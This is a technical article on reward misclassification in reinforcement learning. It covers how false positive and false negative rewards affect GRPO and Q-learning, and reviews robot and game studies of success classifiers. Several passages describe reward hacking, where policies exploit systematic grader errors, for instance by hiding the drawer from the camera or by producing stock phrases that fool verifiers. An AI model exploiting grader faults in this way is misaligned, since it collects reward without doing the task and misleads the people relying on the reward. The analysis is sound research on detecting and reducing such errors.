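# Reward misclassification in reinforcement learning: what happens when failures are rewarded and successes are not

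## How a wrong reward label changes what is learned

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task. A grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more frequent. Engineers use this method to train robots to push, grasp and open things, and to train language models to write code and solve mathematics problems. Reward misclassification happens when a failed attempt gets the score for a success, or a successful attempt gets the score for a failure. The algorithm usually has no other evidence of how the attempt went, so it adjusts the system as much as it would if the reward were correct.

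Wrong rewards are common because exact ones are hard to obtain. A simulator can compute the reward from the stored position of every object, but a robot in a real room has only its sensors. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, list equipment that roboticists have added during training to get around this, from motion-capture markers to scales under the objects, and note that it is poorly suited to rope, cloth or food. More often, a program judges the attempt instead. A reward model is a trained model that scores attempts. A success classifier is a reward model that only reports whether the attempt achieved the task, and a verifier is a program or model that checks a language model's answer and returns right or wrong. Some of these graders are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text.

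### How the reward enters the training

The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the trained system chooses its actions. For example, a robot's policy turns a camera image into an arm movement, and a language model's policy turns the text so far into the next piece of text. One complete attempt is called a rollout, or an episode in robotics. Rewards can come at every step of a rollout or only once. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the classic exercise of balancing a pole on a cart, where the policy earns 1 for each step the pole stays up. For a language model, the rollout is usually one prompt with one full answer, and a single reward covers the whole answer, so a wrong reward affects every word in it.

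Policy-gradient methods are the most common way of training language models on rewards. For each action in a rollout, the algorithm works out which change to the network's parameters would make that action more probable, and multiplies that change by a score:

change in parameters ∝ score × ∇ log π(action | situation)

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and ∇ log π is the direction in which the parameters have to move to raise it. A positive score makes the action more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely. The reward affects the update only through the score, and the algorithm does not use any information about why the grader gave that reward.

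The raw reward makes a poor score, because a reward of 0 or 1 never makes the rollout that earned it less likely. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of recent rollouts, and use the difference, called the advantage. Lambert shows that a baseline that does not depend on the action makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value. A success that the grader marks 0 has no effect without a baseline, but with one it has a negative advantage whenever other rollouts earned a reward, so the update makes that success less likely.

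Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced, takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt. The policy writes G answers, the grader gives each a reward r, and the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

GRPO also clips its updates, so an answer stops pushing the policy in the direction given by its advantage once the policy has moved a set distance that way from the version that generated the answer. This limits how much one wrong label can change the policy in a single batch, but the effect of a mistake that the grader keeps repeating can still build up over many batches.

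A KL penalty applies throughout the training run. It subtracts from the reward a multiple β of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, between the trained policy and the policy it started as. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point. The penalty reduces what the policy learns from a grader's mistakes, but also what it learns from the grader's correct labels. Lambert observes that many set-ups for training reasoning models now switch it off.

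Robot systems often use Q-learning instead, or methods built on it. A network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after action a in situation s, and training moves the estimate toward a target known as the Bellman update:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation)

The discount γ is a number a little below 1. The second term passes a reward back to earlier steps. Suppose a robot earns 1 for the pull that opens a drawer and γ is 0.9. The pull gets a value of 1, the grasp before it 0.9 and the approach before that 0.81, although only the pull earned a reward. A false reward travels back in the same way. If a classifier reports an open drawer whenever the gripper hides the drawer from the camera, then hiding the drawer gains value, and so do the movements that lead up to it. That value can exceed a single reward if the false reward repeats. Lin and colleagues use the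 fact that a robot earning a reward R at every step has a Q-value of R/(1 − γ), so a state where the classifier keeps giving 1 by mistake has a value of 10 when γ is 0.9. Many Q-learning systems also store old experience and train on it again, so one wrong label affects many updates.

### Two errors and their rates

A false positive reward is a reward for success given to a failed rollout. A false negative reward is a failure label, or too low a score, given to a successful rollout. Both are defined relative to a ground-truth reward, the one a perfect judge of the task would give. Lin and colleagues formalize this for a robot, using an unknown function f that maps each observation to the true state of the world. A false positive occurs when the observation is in the set that earns a reward but the state f(observation) is outside the set of states in which the task is done. Since f is unknown,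 measuring the errors requires a second, more trustworthy source of labels. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by working on arithmetic, where an exact checker exists, and deliberately adding faults to the checker.

The false positive rate is the share of failures that the grader rewards, and the false negative rate is the share of successes that it does not. Youden's index combines them:

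J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) interpret J in *Rate or Fate?* as a grader's net power to tell good rollouts from bad. A perfect grader has J = 1. At J = 0, the grader is as likely to reward a failure as a success, so its rewards carry no information. Below 0, it is more likely to reward a failure than a success.

J can differ a great deal from accuracy, the share of labels that are correct. If a policy succeeds in 5 of 100 rollouts and a grader marks all 100 as failures, the grader is 95% accurate. But its false positive rate is 0 and its false negative rate is 100%, so J is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the grader's labels.

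### Why most rewards can go to failures

A false positive rate of 10% sounds as if one reward in ten were false. The rate is a share of failures, though, and early in training failures may be nearly all there is. Take a grader with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%. Of 100 rollouts, let 5 succeed. The grader rewards 4 of the 5 successes and, on average, 9.5 of the 95 failures, so about 70% of the rewards go to failures. The same grader looks quite different once the policy has improved:

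| Successes in 100 rollouts | Rewarded successes | Rewarded failures | Share of rewards that go to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 93% |
| 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 70% |
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 33% |
| 50 | 40 | 5 | 11% |
| 80 | 64 | 2 | 3% |

When fewer than one in nine attempts succeed, more than half of this grader's rewards go to failures. The share of false rewards is therefore highest for hard tasks and untrained policies, even though the grader's error rates stay the same.

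It does not follow that the policy learns to fail. The 9.5 false rewards are spread over 95 failures, which makes 0.1 each, while the 4 true ones are spread over 5 successes, which makes 0.8 each. Success still pays better, by 0.7, and 0.7 is J. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove the general form:

average reward = false positive rate + J × ground-truth reward

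Subtracting the baseline, which is the average reward, removes the constant part that all attempts share. With 5 successes in 100 attempts, the average reward is 0.135, so the average advantage is +0.665 for a success and −0.035 for a failure. With 80 successes, the average reward is 0.66, and the advantages are +0.14 and −0.56. The gap between them, J, is 0.7 in both cases. As long as J is positive, the average update favours success, and under GRPO the size of J also determines the speed of learning, as Rad and colleagues derive.

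Cai and colleagues state two assumptions that the proof needs. The grader's error rates must be the same for every task and every answer, and among answers that are equally right or wrong, the chance of a grading error must not depend on what the policy wrote. They add that real verifiers can violate both assumptions, for instance when a stock phrase in an answer makes a false positive more likely.

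### One group of eight

Averages describe what happens over many rollouts. GRPO computes its advantages inside small groups, and there a single label can decide the whole update.

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a prompt, all of them wrong. A correct grader gives each a reward of zero, which equals the group mean, so these answers do not change the policy. If the grader mistakenly gives one of them a reward of 1, the mean becomes 0.125 and the standard deviation becomes √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The rewarded answer gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or about +2.65, and each of the other seven gets about −0.38. A lone correct answer among seven wrong ones would also get +2.65, so the policy moves toward the wrong answer as strongly as it would have moved toward a correct one.

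The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is computed, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, notes in general terms. The figures above come from dividing by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025); dividing by seven instead gives +2.47 and −0.35. Much of the advantage's size comes from dividing by a small standard deviation. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division, and there the same mistake produces an advantage of only +0.875. Omitting it weakens rare true successes just as much, and on hard problems those may be the most useful responses in the batch.

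If one of the eight answers is correct and the grader misses it, the labels are again eight zeros, and the policy learns nothing from the group even though it contained a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, note that groups with identical rewards are common even under a correct verifier, and that one variant of GRPO discards them. A false negative is therefore often hard to distinguish in the training logs from a problem that was too difficult.

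When other answers in the group earn a reward, a missed success pushes the policy away from a correct answer. If all eight answers are correct and the grader misses one, the policy is pushed strongly away from the missed answer, which gets −2.65, while the other seven get +0.38 each. These are the earlier case's figures with the signs reversed. Within a group, a single false positive therefore has the most effect on problems that the policy nearly always fails, and a single false negative on problems that it has nearly mastered. Both errors can also occur in the same group. If the grader misses the only success and rewards a failure, the failure gets +2.65 and the success −0.38.

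At the 10% false positive rate used above, a group of eight failures contains at least one false reward about 57% of the time. If every failure is equally likely to be falsely rewarded, the resulting updates go in different directions and mostly cancel over many groups, which leaves noise and slower progress, but the updates add up if the false rewards keep falling on the same kind of failure.

### Random errors and systematic ones

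Egashira and colleagues define an error as random if, given the true outcome, its probability does not depend on the task or the policy's output. The usual model is a grader that flips its verdict with a fixed probability, so the two error rates stay constant throughout training. A systematic error depends on the task and the output. For example, a verifier might accept any number close to the right one, or any answer that contains a certain keyword. The verifier then repeats its mistake when the policy repeats the behaviour, and the error rates can shift during training as the policy learns to trigger or avoid the mistake.

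The grader from the table would have the same error rates, and so the same J, if all its false rewards came from one kind of failure. Suppose there are still 5 successes and 95 failures, but in 10 of the failures the robot's gripper ends up in front of the camera and hides the drawer. If the grader rewards 95% of those 10 failures and none of the others, its false positive rate is still 10% and J is still 0.7. But the average reward is now 0.95 for hiding the drawer, 0.8 for opening it and 0 for everything else, so the behaviour with the highest average reward is a failure.

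Training on these rewards would look healthy at first. The overall average reward is 0.135, so opening the drawer and hiding it both have positive advantages, and both become more common as the failures that receive no reward become rarer. Once those failures have disappeared, only the two rewarded behaviours remain, and the average lies between 0.8 and 0.95. Real successes now fall below the average, and the policy begins to unlearn them. The classifier has not changed, but its false positive rate has risen from 10% to 95% because every remaining failure is of the kind that fools it, and J has dropped from 0.7 to −0.15. Anyone who measured the error rates only before training would have expected the policy to improve.

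A systematic false positive does this damage only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi call such errors exploitable. A policy that never blocks the camera, for example, never collects the reward for doing so. Other systematic errors come from the task and are outside the policy's control. A wrong entry in an answer key makes the verifier err every time that question comes up, but the policy cannot make it come up more often.

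A policy can learn to avoid systematic false negatives. A checker that compares strings may reject "1/2" when the key has "0.5", an example from Gupta and Joshi. Answers written as decimals still earn a reward, so training shifts the policy toward decimals, and the false negative rate falls even though the checker hasn't changed. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that if only some ways of reaching a goal are rewarded, a robot can learn those, though learning may be slower and the result less than optimal. The policy can't adapt this way if the checker rejects every form of success that the policy can produce.

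### A wrong label and a wrong goal

Egashira and colleagues class the exploitation of systematic false positives as a special case of reward hacking, in which a policy collects high reward without doing the intended task. Reward hacking can also occur when every label is correct, because the designer specified the wrong goal. For example, if the rule for the drawer task is that the handle must move ten centimetres, the robot could tear the handle off and carry it away, and a sensor that reports ten centimetres would be correct. Gupta and Joshi point to a similar gap in formal mathematics. Lean, a program that checks proofs, can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

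The two faults need different repairs. A more accurate sensor or a stronger proof checker would not change either of these rewards, because the rule itself is wrong. Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction for language models that grade against a written list of criteria, where a better grader corrects wrong verdicts but not wrong criteria.

Whether a reward is wrong depends on what counts as the ground truth. An answer that reaches the correct final number through faulty reasoning deserves its reward if the task is to give that number, but the reward is a false positive if the task also includes sound reasoning. A published error rate is therefore ambiguous unless it comes with a statement of what a perfect judge would have rewarded.

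## Two simulated tests of which error does more harm

A stricter grader rewards fewer failures but misses more successes. Choosing how strict to make a grader would be easy if one error did much more harm than the other. Two studies compared the errors in simulators, one with robot arms and the other with agents that follow written instructions in games. Both concluded that false positives (rewarded failures) are worse, although part of the difference comes from how they set up the comparison.

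### Flipped rewards in a reaching task

Lin and colleagues test this in a section titled "Reward Misclassifications", using a simulated arm that has to bring its gripper to a target point. The policy receives the gripper's three-dimensional position and chooses how to move it. The correct reward at each step is positive if the gripper is within a small distance of the target, and negative otherwise.

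They corrupted this reward in two separate sets of runs. In the first, they turned each negative reward positive with a fixed probability and left the positive rewards unchanged. In the second, they turned each positive reward negative with a fixed probability. All runs used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a relative of Q-learning for continuous movements. In DDPG, one network estimates Q and a second network, the policy, learns to choose actions with a high estimate. They combined DDPG with goal relabelling, which turns failed attempts into examples of success at a different goal.

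The arm still learned the task at very high false negative rates, but its performance fell sharply as the false positive rate rose. According to Lin and colleagues, this is because a false positive draws the policy back to a state in which the task is not done, whereas after a false negative the policy can still learn from the successes that are rewarded.

This explanation fits systematic errors better than the random ones in the experiment. Random flips don't reward any particular failure more than others, and Rad and colleagues find that J depends equally on both error rates. But when successes are rare, the same error rate corrupts far more failure labels than success labels. If the gripper is at the target in 5 of 100 steps, a 20% error rate flips about 19 failure labels and 1 success label. False positives therefore give the algorithm far more noise to average out than false negatives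 do. Relabelling narrows this difference by adding successes to the training data, but it also leaves many correct positive rewards even when the false negative rate is high.

### Rewarding only an exact match

Lin and colleagues then designed an "indicator reward" to avoid false positives entirely, while accepting many false negatives. The robot receives an image of the goal, and the reward is positive only if the camera image after a move is identical to it. A positive reward can never be false if identical images always show the same state of the world. That condition fails when something blocks the view, for example when the gripper hides the drawer.

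The indicator reward would be useless on its own. Two camera images of a continuous world almost never match exactly, so every attempt would count as a failure and J would be 0.

Goal relabelling solves this problem. Suppose the robot is supposed to push a rope into an S shape, but the rope ends up as a C. The push failed, but it would have succeeded if the goal had been the C. The algorithm therefore replaces the goal image in the stored record of the push with the image of the C. The goal image is now identical to the image of the result, so the reward is positive and correct. The changed record is valid for training because the rope's response to a push does not depend on the goal, and because Q-learning can learn from moves that another policy chose. The Q network takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about reaching the C can also help it reach the S.

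Lin and colleagues choose the goal for each stored move at random, in proportions that they call reward balancing:

- With probability 0.45, the goal becomes the image right after the move, which makes the reward positive.
- With probability 0.45, the goal becomes an image from later in the same episode. The reward is then almost always negative, and it may be a false negative if little changed in between.
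- With probability 0.1, the original goal stays, and the reward is again almost always negative.

About 45% of the rewards are therefore positive. The network learns from the later images how value passes back to earlier moves, and the original goals keep the training close to the real task. The usual form of relabelling, which Lin and colleagues used as a comparison, picks a random later image 90% of the time. If the image right after the move counts as a later one, this gives a positive reward to about 8% of moves in a 50-step episode, but to 55% in a three-step episode. This difference fits the results they got when they removed one component at a time. Balancing was necessary for the best results in two 50-step reaching tasks, whereas the agent could not learn the three-push rope task without the other component, reward filtering.

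Filtering discards moves whose negative reward is probably false. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the discount γ is 0.9. A robot that reaches the goal and stays there receives 1 at every step, which is worth R/(1 − γ) = 10. A move that fails to reach the goal receives 0 now and at most 1 at every later step, so it is worth at most 0.9 × 10 = 9. The algorithm therefore leaves a move out of training if its reward is 0 but the network estimates its value above a threshold between 9 and 10, such as 9.5.

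The filter depends on the network giving similar values to similar images. A rope a millimetre from its goal position gets a reward of 0, but it looks almost the same as relabelled successes with a value of 10, so its estimated value should also be close to 10. The estimates have to be quite accurate for this to work. The experiments used rewards of 1 and −1, a discount of 0.98 for 50-step episodes, and a threshold at the midpoint of the allowed range. By the same calculation, that range runs from 48 to 50, so the threshold is 49. If the network overestimated values, the filter would throw away correct failure labels, so Lin and colleagues start the network with low estimates.

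They also calculate how much the strict reward can slow a fully trained policy, which heads for the exact goal even though any state close enough to it would do. Let t₁ be the fewest steps needed to reach any acceptable state, and let d be the most steps needed to get from one acceptable state to another. The robot could reach an acceptable state in t₁ steps and the exact goal in at most d more, so the policy takes at most (t₁ + d)/t₁ times as long as necessary. If d = 4, that is at most 24 steps instead of 20 when t₁ = 20, and at most 6 instead of 2 when t₁ = 2. The bound applies only after learning has converged, so it doesn't limit how much longer training takes.

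In the rope task, the hardest test, a simulated robot had three pushes to bring a rope of 15 links into a given shape, using colour and depth images. Lin and colleagues compared their method with training on the ground-truth reward and on three rewards based on learned measures of image similarity. Only their method and the ground-truth reward led to reasonable accuracy. With the similarity rewards, the policies reached states that scored well but did not match the goal.

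The method also performed almost as well as the ground-truth reward on a real robot arm that had to reach a position shown in an image. The indicator reward without balancing and filtering did much worse there, and training eventually diverged. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the many negative rewards, a large part of which were false. False negatives can therefore ruin training even with goal relabelling. All these experiments used only two random seeds, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

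### Instructions scored by similarity

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested the same asymmetry on agents that play games with a written walkthrough. The game itself gives a reward only for reaching the final goal. A VLM adds further rewards along the way, according to how well the agent's behaviour matches the current instruction. The model turns the behaviour and the instruction into two lists of numbers, a and b, called embeddings, and the reward is their cosine similarity:

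cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It measures how much the behaviour and the instruction have in common, not whether the agent finished the task. Suppose the embedding of the paper's example instruction, "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", is the sum of two perpendicular parts of equal length, one for each action. An agent that picked up the tool and stopped would have a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71. An agent that did both in the wrong order would score 1, because a sum is the same in any order.

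Real embeddings are more complicated, but Huang and colleagues found similar faults in them. Similarity scores stayed high when they spoiled the match between a recording and its instruction, for instance by playing the recording backwards, adding "do not" to the instruction, swapping the order of two tasks or cutting one out.

The way rewards accumulated made this worse. The study's two existing reward models, Pixl2R and a version of ELLM, added up the scores for an instruction until the total reached 2, then moved on to the next instruction. At 0.71 per step, an agent could get past "fix a machine" by holding the tool for three steps. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents collected rewards even for falling off cliffs.

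Besides *Montezuma's Revenge*, the study used Minigrid, where the agent has to touch objects in several rooms in the right order, and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. All agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method with clipped updates. Huang and colleagues first fine-tuned the VLMs on expert play from each game. In Crafter, about 98% of the rewards these models gave on held-out data were correct, yet agents trained with them scored well below agents that had only the game's own reward. A learning agent gets into many situations that an expert never does, so a low error rate on expert play is weak evidence that the models are accurate in those situations.

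### How a false reward loosens the bound

For a theoretical explanation, Huang and colleagues turn to Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. That paper studies agents that learn with the help of a heuristic h(s), a guess at V*(s), the total future reward that the best policy would earn from state s. The method adds the heuristic to the reward and multiplies the discount γ by a number β between 0 and 1. At β = 1 the heuristic has no influence. Below that, the trained policy can fall short of the best one partly because of errors in the heuristic, and this part, the bias, has an upper bound:

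bias ≤ (1 − β)γ × (U + O)

U = average over the best policy's path of Σ (βγ)^(t−1) × (V*(sₜ) − h(sₜ))

O = average over the trained policy's path of Σ γ^(t−1) × (h(sₜ) − Ṽ*(sₜ))

Ṽ* is the best achievable value in the altered task. U grows when the heuristic underestimates the value of states on the best route, and O grows when it overestimates the value of states that the trained policy visits. Rewarding the agent for an instruction it has not carried out leads to an overestimate, because the agent still has to go back and carry it out, and so is further from the goal than the heuristic estimates.

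A heuristic is pessimistic if its value for a state never exceeds what the best single move would yield, counting that move's reward plus the heuristic's discounted value for the next state. O is then zero or negative, which leaves only U. A single overestimate can break this condition. Training also steers the policy toward overvalued states, so O can grow. The discounts also give errors more weight in O than in U. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, an error of the same size at every step adds up to as much as 10 times its size in O but less than twice its size in U.

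Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives raise the bound and false negatives leave it unchanged. The claim about false negatives is too strong, because a missed success lowers the heuristic on the best policy's route, which increases U. Cheng and colleagues give an example in which β is 0.5 and the heuristic is zero everywhere, so it never overestimates. The best policy for the altered task is then short-sighted and does badly in the original task. They also prove that adding the same constant to the heuristic in every state changes nothing, so an overestimate only matters if it is larger in some states than in others. The bound is also only a limit on how bad the result can be, so raising it allows a worse policy but doesn't show that training will produce one.

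### What happened in the games

Huang and colleagues also compared the two errors using a reward model that read the true state from the game. One version failed to reward x% of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal, but also gave a small one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. The second version did more harm. As in the reaching task, though, equal percentages did not mean equal amounts of error. In a game with ten subgoals and a thousand locations, an x of 10 would remove one correct reward or add a hundred false ones.

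Another experiment used the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent must leave through a certain door. Some agents also received a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

| Instruction rewards | Success without novelty bonus | Success with novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Also given for coming near a target | not tested | 73.3% |
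| Given for instructions in any order | not tested | 16.7% |

Agents that could earn the rewards in any order kept heading for the door without the key they needed to open it. Huang and colleagues treat the agent with a novelty bonus and no instruction rewards as the extreme case of false negatives, since every instruction reward is missing. On that reading, false negatives did not lower the success rate, while false positives lowered it a great deal. But false negatives were harmless only when the agent had another reason to explore, such as the novelty bonus. In the equally extreme case without the bonus, removing the instruction rewards cut the success rate from 100% to 0%.

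As a remedy, the paper proposes a new reward called BiMI, for binary mutual information. Instead of a running total, the agent gets a single reward for each instruction when the similarity passes a threshold. Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that about 90% of known correct matches pass, and they accept some false negatives as a result. Rewards that occur very often are likely to be false, so they reduce each reward by the share of steps at which the model classified the same instruction as fulfilled in the previous round of training. If the model classified "climb the ladder" as fulfilled at 30% of steps, the reward falls from 1 to 0.7.

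The scores below are for Pixl2R and combine the success rates on the individual instructions.

| Rewards in addition to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for the ELLM variant. Most of the 67% comes from Minigrid, where the score tripled from a very low level. In Crafter, BiMI made the score worse, because agents have to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and the deduction for frequent rewards discourages that. The fixed instructions also suited Crafter poorly. For example, they didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks. The full combination was much better than the novelty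 bonus alone only in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

BiMI is also a weak test of the asymmetry. It changes how often the agent gets a reward and when the agent moves on to the next instruction, so the gains can't be attributed to fewer false positives alone. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks, which have very rare rewards and long sequences of steps, may overstate the harm from false positives, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help exploration.

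### Does the asymmetry hold elsewhere?

In both studies, the agents often had another signal to learn from when false negatives removed rewards. Goal relabelling kept producing correct positive rewards, and agents playing the games received a novelty bonus. Many settings have neither. Relabelling works for a rope because any shape can serve as a goal, but a wrong solution to a mathematics problem is rarely a correct solution to another problem worth training on.

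In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested a small language model on arithmetic, without relabelling. They added errors to exact rewards, varying the balance between false positives and false negatives while keeping the total amount of error the same. Accuracy after training was lower when more of the errors were false positives. This is better evidence for the asymmetry than a test with equal error rates would be, because the number of wrong labels stays the same.

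In a second experiment, rewards came from a majority vote. The model generated several answers to each problem, and those that matched the most common answer earned a reward. Tan and colleagues then used an exact checker to correct some of the wrong rewards.

| Wrong rewards corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6% |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4% |
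| 50% of false positives | 83.1% |
| All false positives | 96.0% |
| All false negatives | 74.8% |

Majority voting accounts for much of the large gap between the last two rows. Suppose that 16 of 32 answers agree on the same wrong number, 8 are correct and 8 are wrong in other ways. The vote produces 16 false positives and 8 false negatives. Correcting only the false positives leaves 32 rewards of zero, so under GRPO the group has no effect on the policy. Because of the remaining false negatives, the model misses a chance to learn from this problem, but it isn't trained toward a wrong answer. Correcting only the false negatives leaves 24 rewarded answers, 16 of them wrong, and the policy moves toward the wrong number as well as the right one. Correcting all the false positives also usually fixes more labels, because the wrong majority answer is at least as common as the correct one.

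The effect of an error also depends on which behaviour is misscored. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some reward errors barely affect policy-gradient training, for example when the policy hardly ever produces the misscored output, and that others can help. Training can draw the policy toward mediocre outputs and keep it stuck on them for a very long time, so scoring them too low may help.

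Some robotics researchers already prefer to miss some successes rather than reward failures. *VLAW* (2026) uses a VLM to classify a video of each attempt as a success or failure. The VLM's yes-or-no outputs produced too many false positives, so the paper counts an attempt as a success only if the VLM gives "yes" a probability above 0.8.

Strictness has a limit, however, because Lin and colleagues' argument requires that some successes still earn a reward. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a method that can fail to meet this requirement. The reward comes from a network that learns to tell an expert's attempts from the agent's, with all of the agent's attempts, even successful ones, used as negative examples. This works while the agent always fails. As the agent improves, the network can no longer use success to tell the two apart and has to rely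 on irrelevant quirks of the expert's behaviour, so the agent's successes can earn as little as its failures.

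## Success classifiers that robots fool, and the repair that punishes success

Using a robot's own attempts as negative examples stops it from collecting rewards for states that a success classifier mistakes for success. But some of those attempts do succeed, and this practice mislabels them as failures.

### A classifier that never changes

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describe the simplest way to train a robot with a success classifier:

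1. A person collects camera images of the scene and labels each one as a success or a failure.
2. A neural network learns from them to estimate the probability that an image s shows a success.
3. The robot trains with the logarithm of that probability as its reward, while the classifier stays fixed.

The logarithm is 0 when the classifier is certain of success, about −0.7 at a probability of 50% and −4.6 at 1%. The probability often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, so this reward can guide the robot before it has ever succeeded.

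The classifier can be fooled because the person's images cover only a small part of what the camera can record. Suppose the task is to push a mug onto a coaster, and every failure image shows the mug elsewhere on the table with the coaster in full view. A network can separate the successes from the failures by checking whether something covers the coaster, but it would then also give a high score to an image of the robot's arm covering the coaster. No such image was in the training set, but reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well, and holding an arm over the coaster is easier than pushing the mug onto it.

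Someone who noticed this could add failure images with the arm over the coaster, but the policy might then find another gap. Failures at a task tend to vary much more than successes. Singh and colleagues write that how much the policy exploits the classifier depends strongly on the choice of negative examples. A fixed classifier prevents this exploitation only if its negative examples cover the full range of states the robot could reach.

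### The robot's attempts as negative examples

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) takes the classifier's negative examples from the policy's own behavior, so a person provides only examples of success. The method, VICE, repeatedly runs the policy and records its states and actions, trains the classifier to tell the success examples from these recordings, and updates the policy using the new classifier's reward.

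If the policy learns to hold the arm over the coaster, recordings of that behaviour fill the set of negatives. The classifier then gives the behaviour a lower score, and the policy stops being rewarded for it. The negatives don't have to cover every possible state, because they accumulate in the states the policy visits, and a false positive elsewhere does no harm until the policy gets there.

The classifier in VICE has a fixed form:

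D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

D is the estimated probability that a state and action come from the success examples, and π(a | s) is the known probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The network only has to learn f, which also serves as the reward. In theory, f converges to the logarithm of the probability of success.

VICE treats success as an event, and the designer chooses whether the event should happen at every step, at a particular time or at least once. Fu and colleagues describe a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for picking up dirt, so it dumps the dirt and picks it up again. If the goal is for the event to happen at least once, repeating a success that is already certain adds nothing. But uncertain successes can add up, because the formula treats each step as a separate chance. A robot that spends ten steps in a state with an estimated success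 probability of 30% gets a combined probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, even if that state is a failure.

VICE also needed too much data for real robots. According to Singh and colleagues, it requires millions of steps of experience and a large set of success examples, from several thousand to about 50,000 when the input is images. With only a few examples, the classifier can memorize them instead of learning what success looks like.

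### Asking a person about the highest score

Singh and colleagues reduced the number of examples needed by asking a person for a few labels during training. At fixed intervals, their system takes the images collected since the last query and selects the one with the highest estimated probability of success. The person says whether it shows a success, and the system adds the labeled image to its training data. They call this method reinforcement learning with active queries, or RAQ.

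In active learning, people usually label the image that the classifier is least certain about. Singh and colleagues found that this did not work very well, because the aim is to remove the false positives that the policy exploits, rather than to classify every state correctly. Those false positives are among the images with high scores. Most uncertain images are failures anyway, and labels for them add little.

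The queries have a different effect in VICE-RAQ, which combines them with VICE. If the person answers "no", nothing changes, because VICE already uses every recorded image as a negative. If the person answers "yes", the image is added to the success examples. The person's answers therefore mainly correct missed successes, since the negatives from the robot's attempts already counter false positives.

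Two other changes made training practical on a real robot. The first was soft actor-critic, an algorithm related to Q-learning that reuses stored experience, so the classifier's negative examples come from all of this experience rather than only the latest attempts. The second was mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of images with blended labels. For example, a blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7. This makes the scores change more gradually between failure and success.

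### Three tasks on a real arm

Singh and colleagues tested each method on three simulated robot tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, opening a cabinet door by 45 degrees and picking up a tennis ball. They gave each method ten success images per task and ran it with five random seeds. VICE solved the pushing task in every run, with or without queries. On the door, VICE-RAQ came close to 100%, while VICE alone and queries alone each failed in some runs. The fixed classifier failed in nearly every run on the door, and so did an exact reward given only for success, because the robot almost never earned that reward by chance.

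The real robot was an arm with seven joints, and the policy's only input was camera images of 84 × 84 pixels. Singh and colleagues provided 80 success images per task and tested each trained policy ten times.

| Task | Training time with VICE-RAQ | Queries | Fixed classifier | Queries alone | VICE alone | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
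| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book into a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The person labelled at most 75 images per task, out of thousands of steps. The fixed classifier never produced a working policy, and only the combined method succeeded at all three tasks. Ten trials give only a rough success rate, since a policy that succeeds 75% of the time would pass all ten about 6% of the time. The gap between 0% and 100% is too large to be explained by chance in ten trials, although the simulated results varied a good deal from one training run to the next.

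### When successes become negatives

Once the robot learns to push the mug onto the coaster, the negative examples also include recordings of its successes. The size of the effect depends on how often the robot succeeds.

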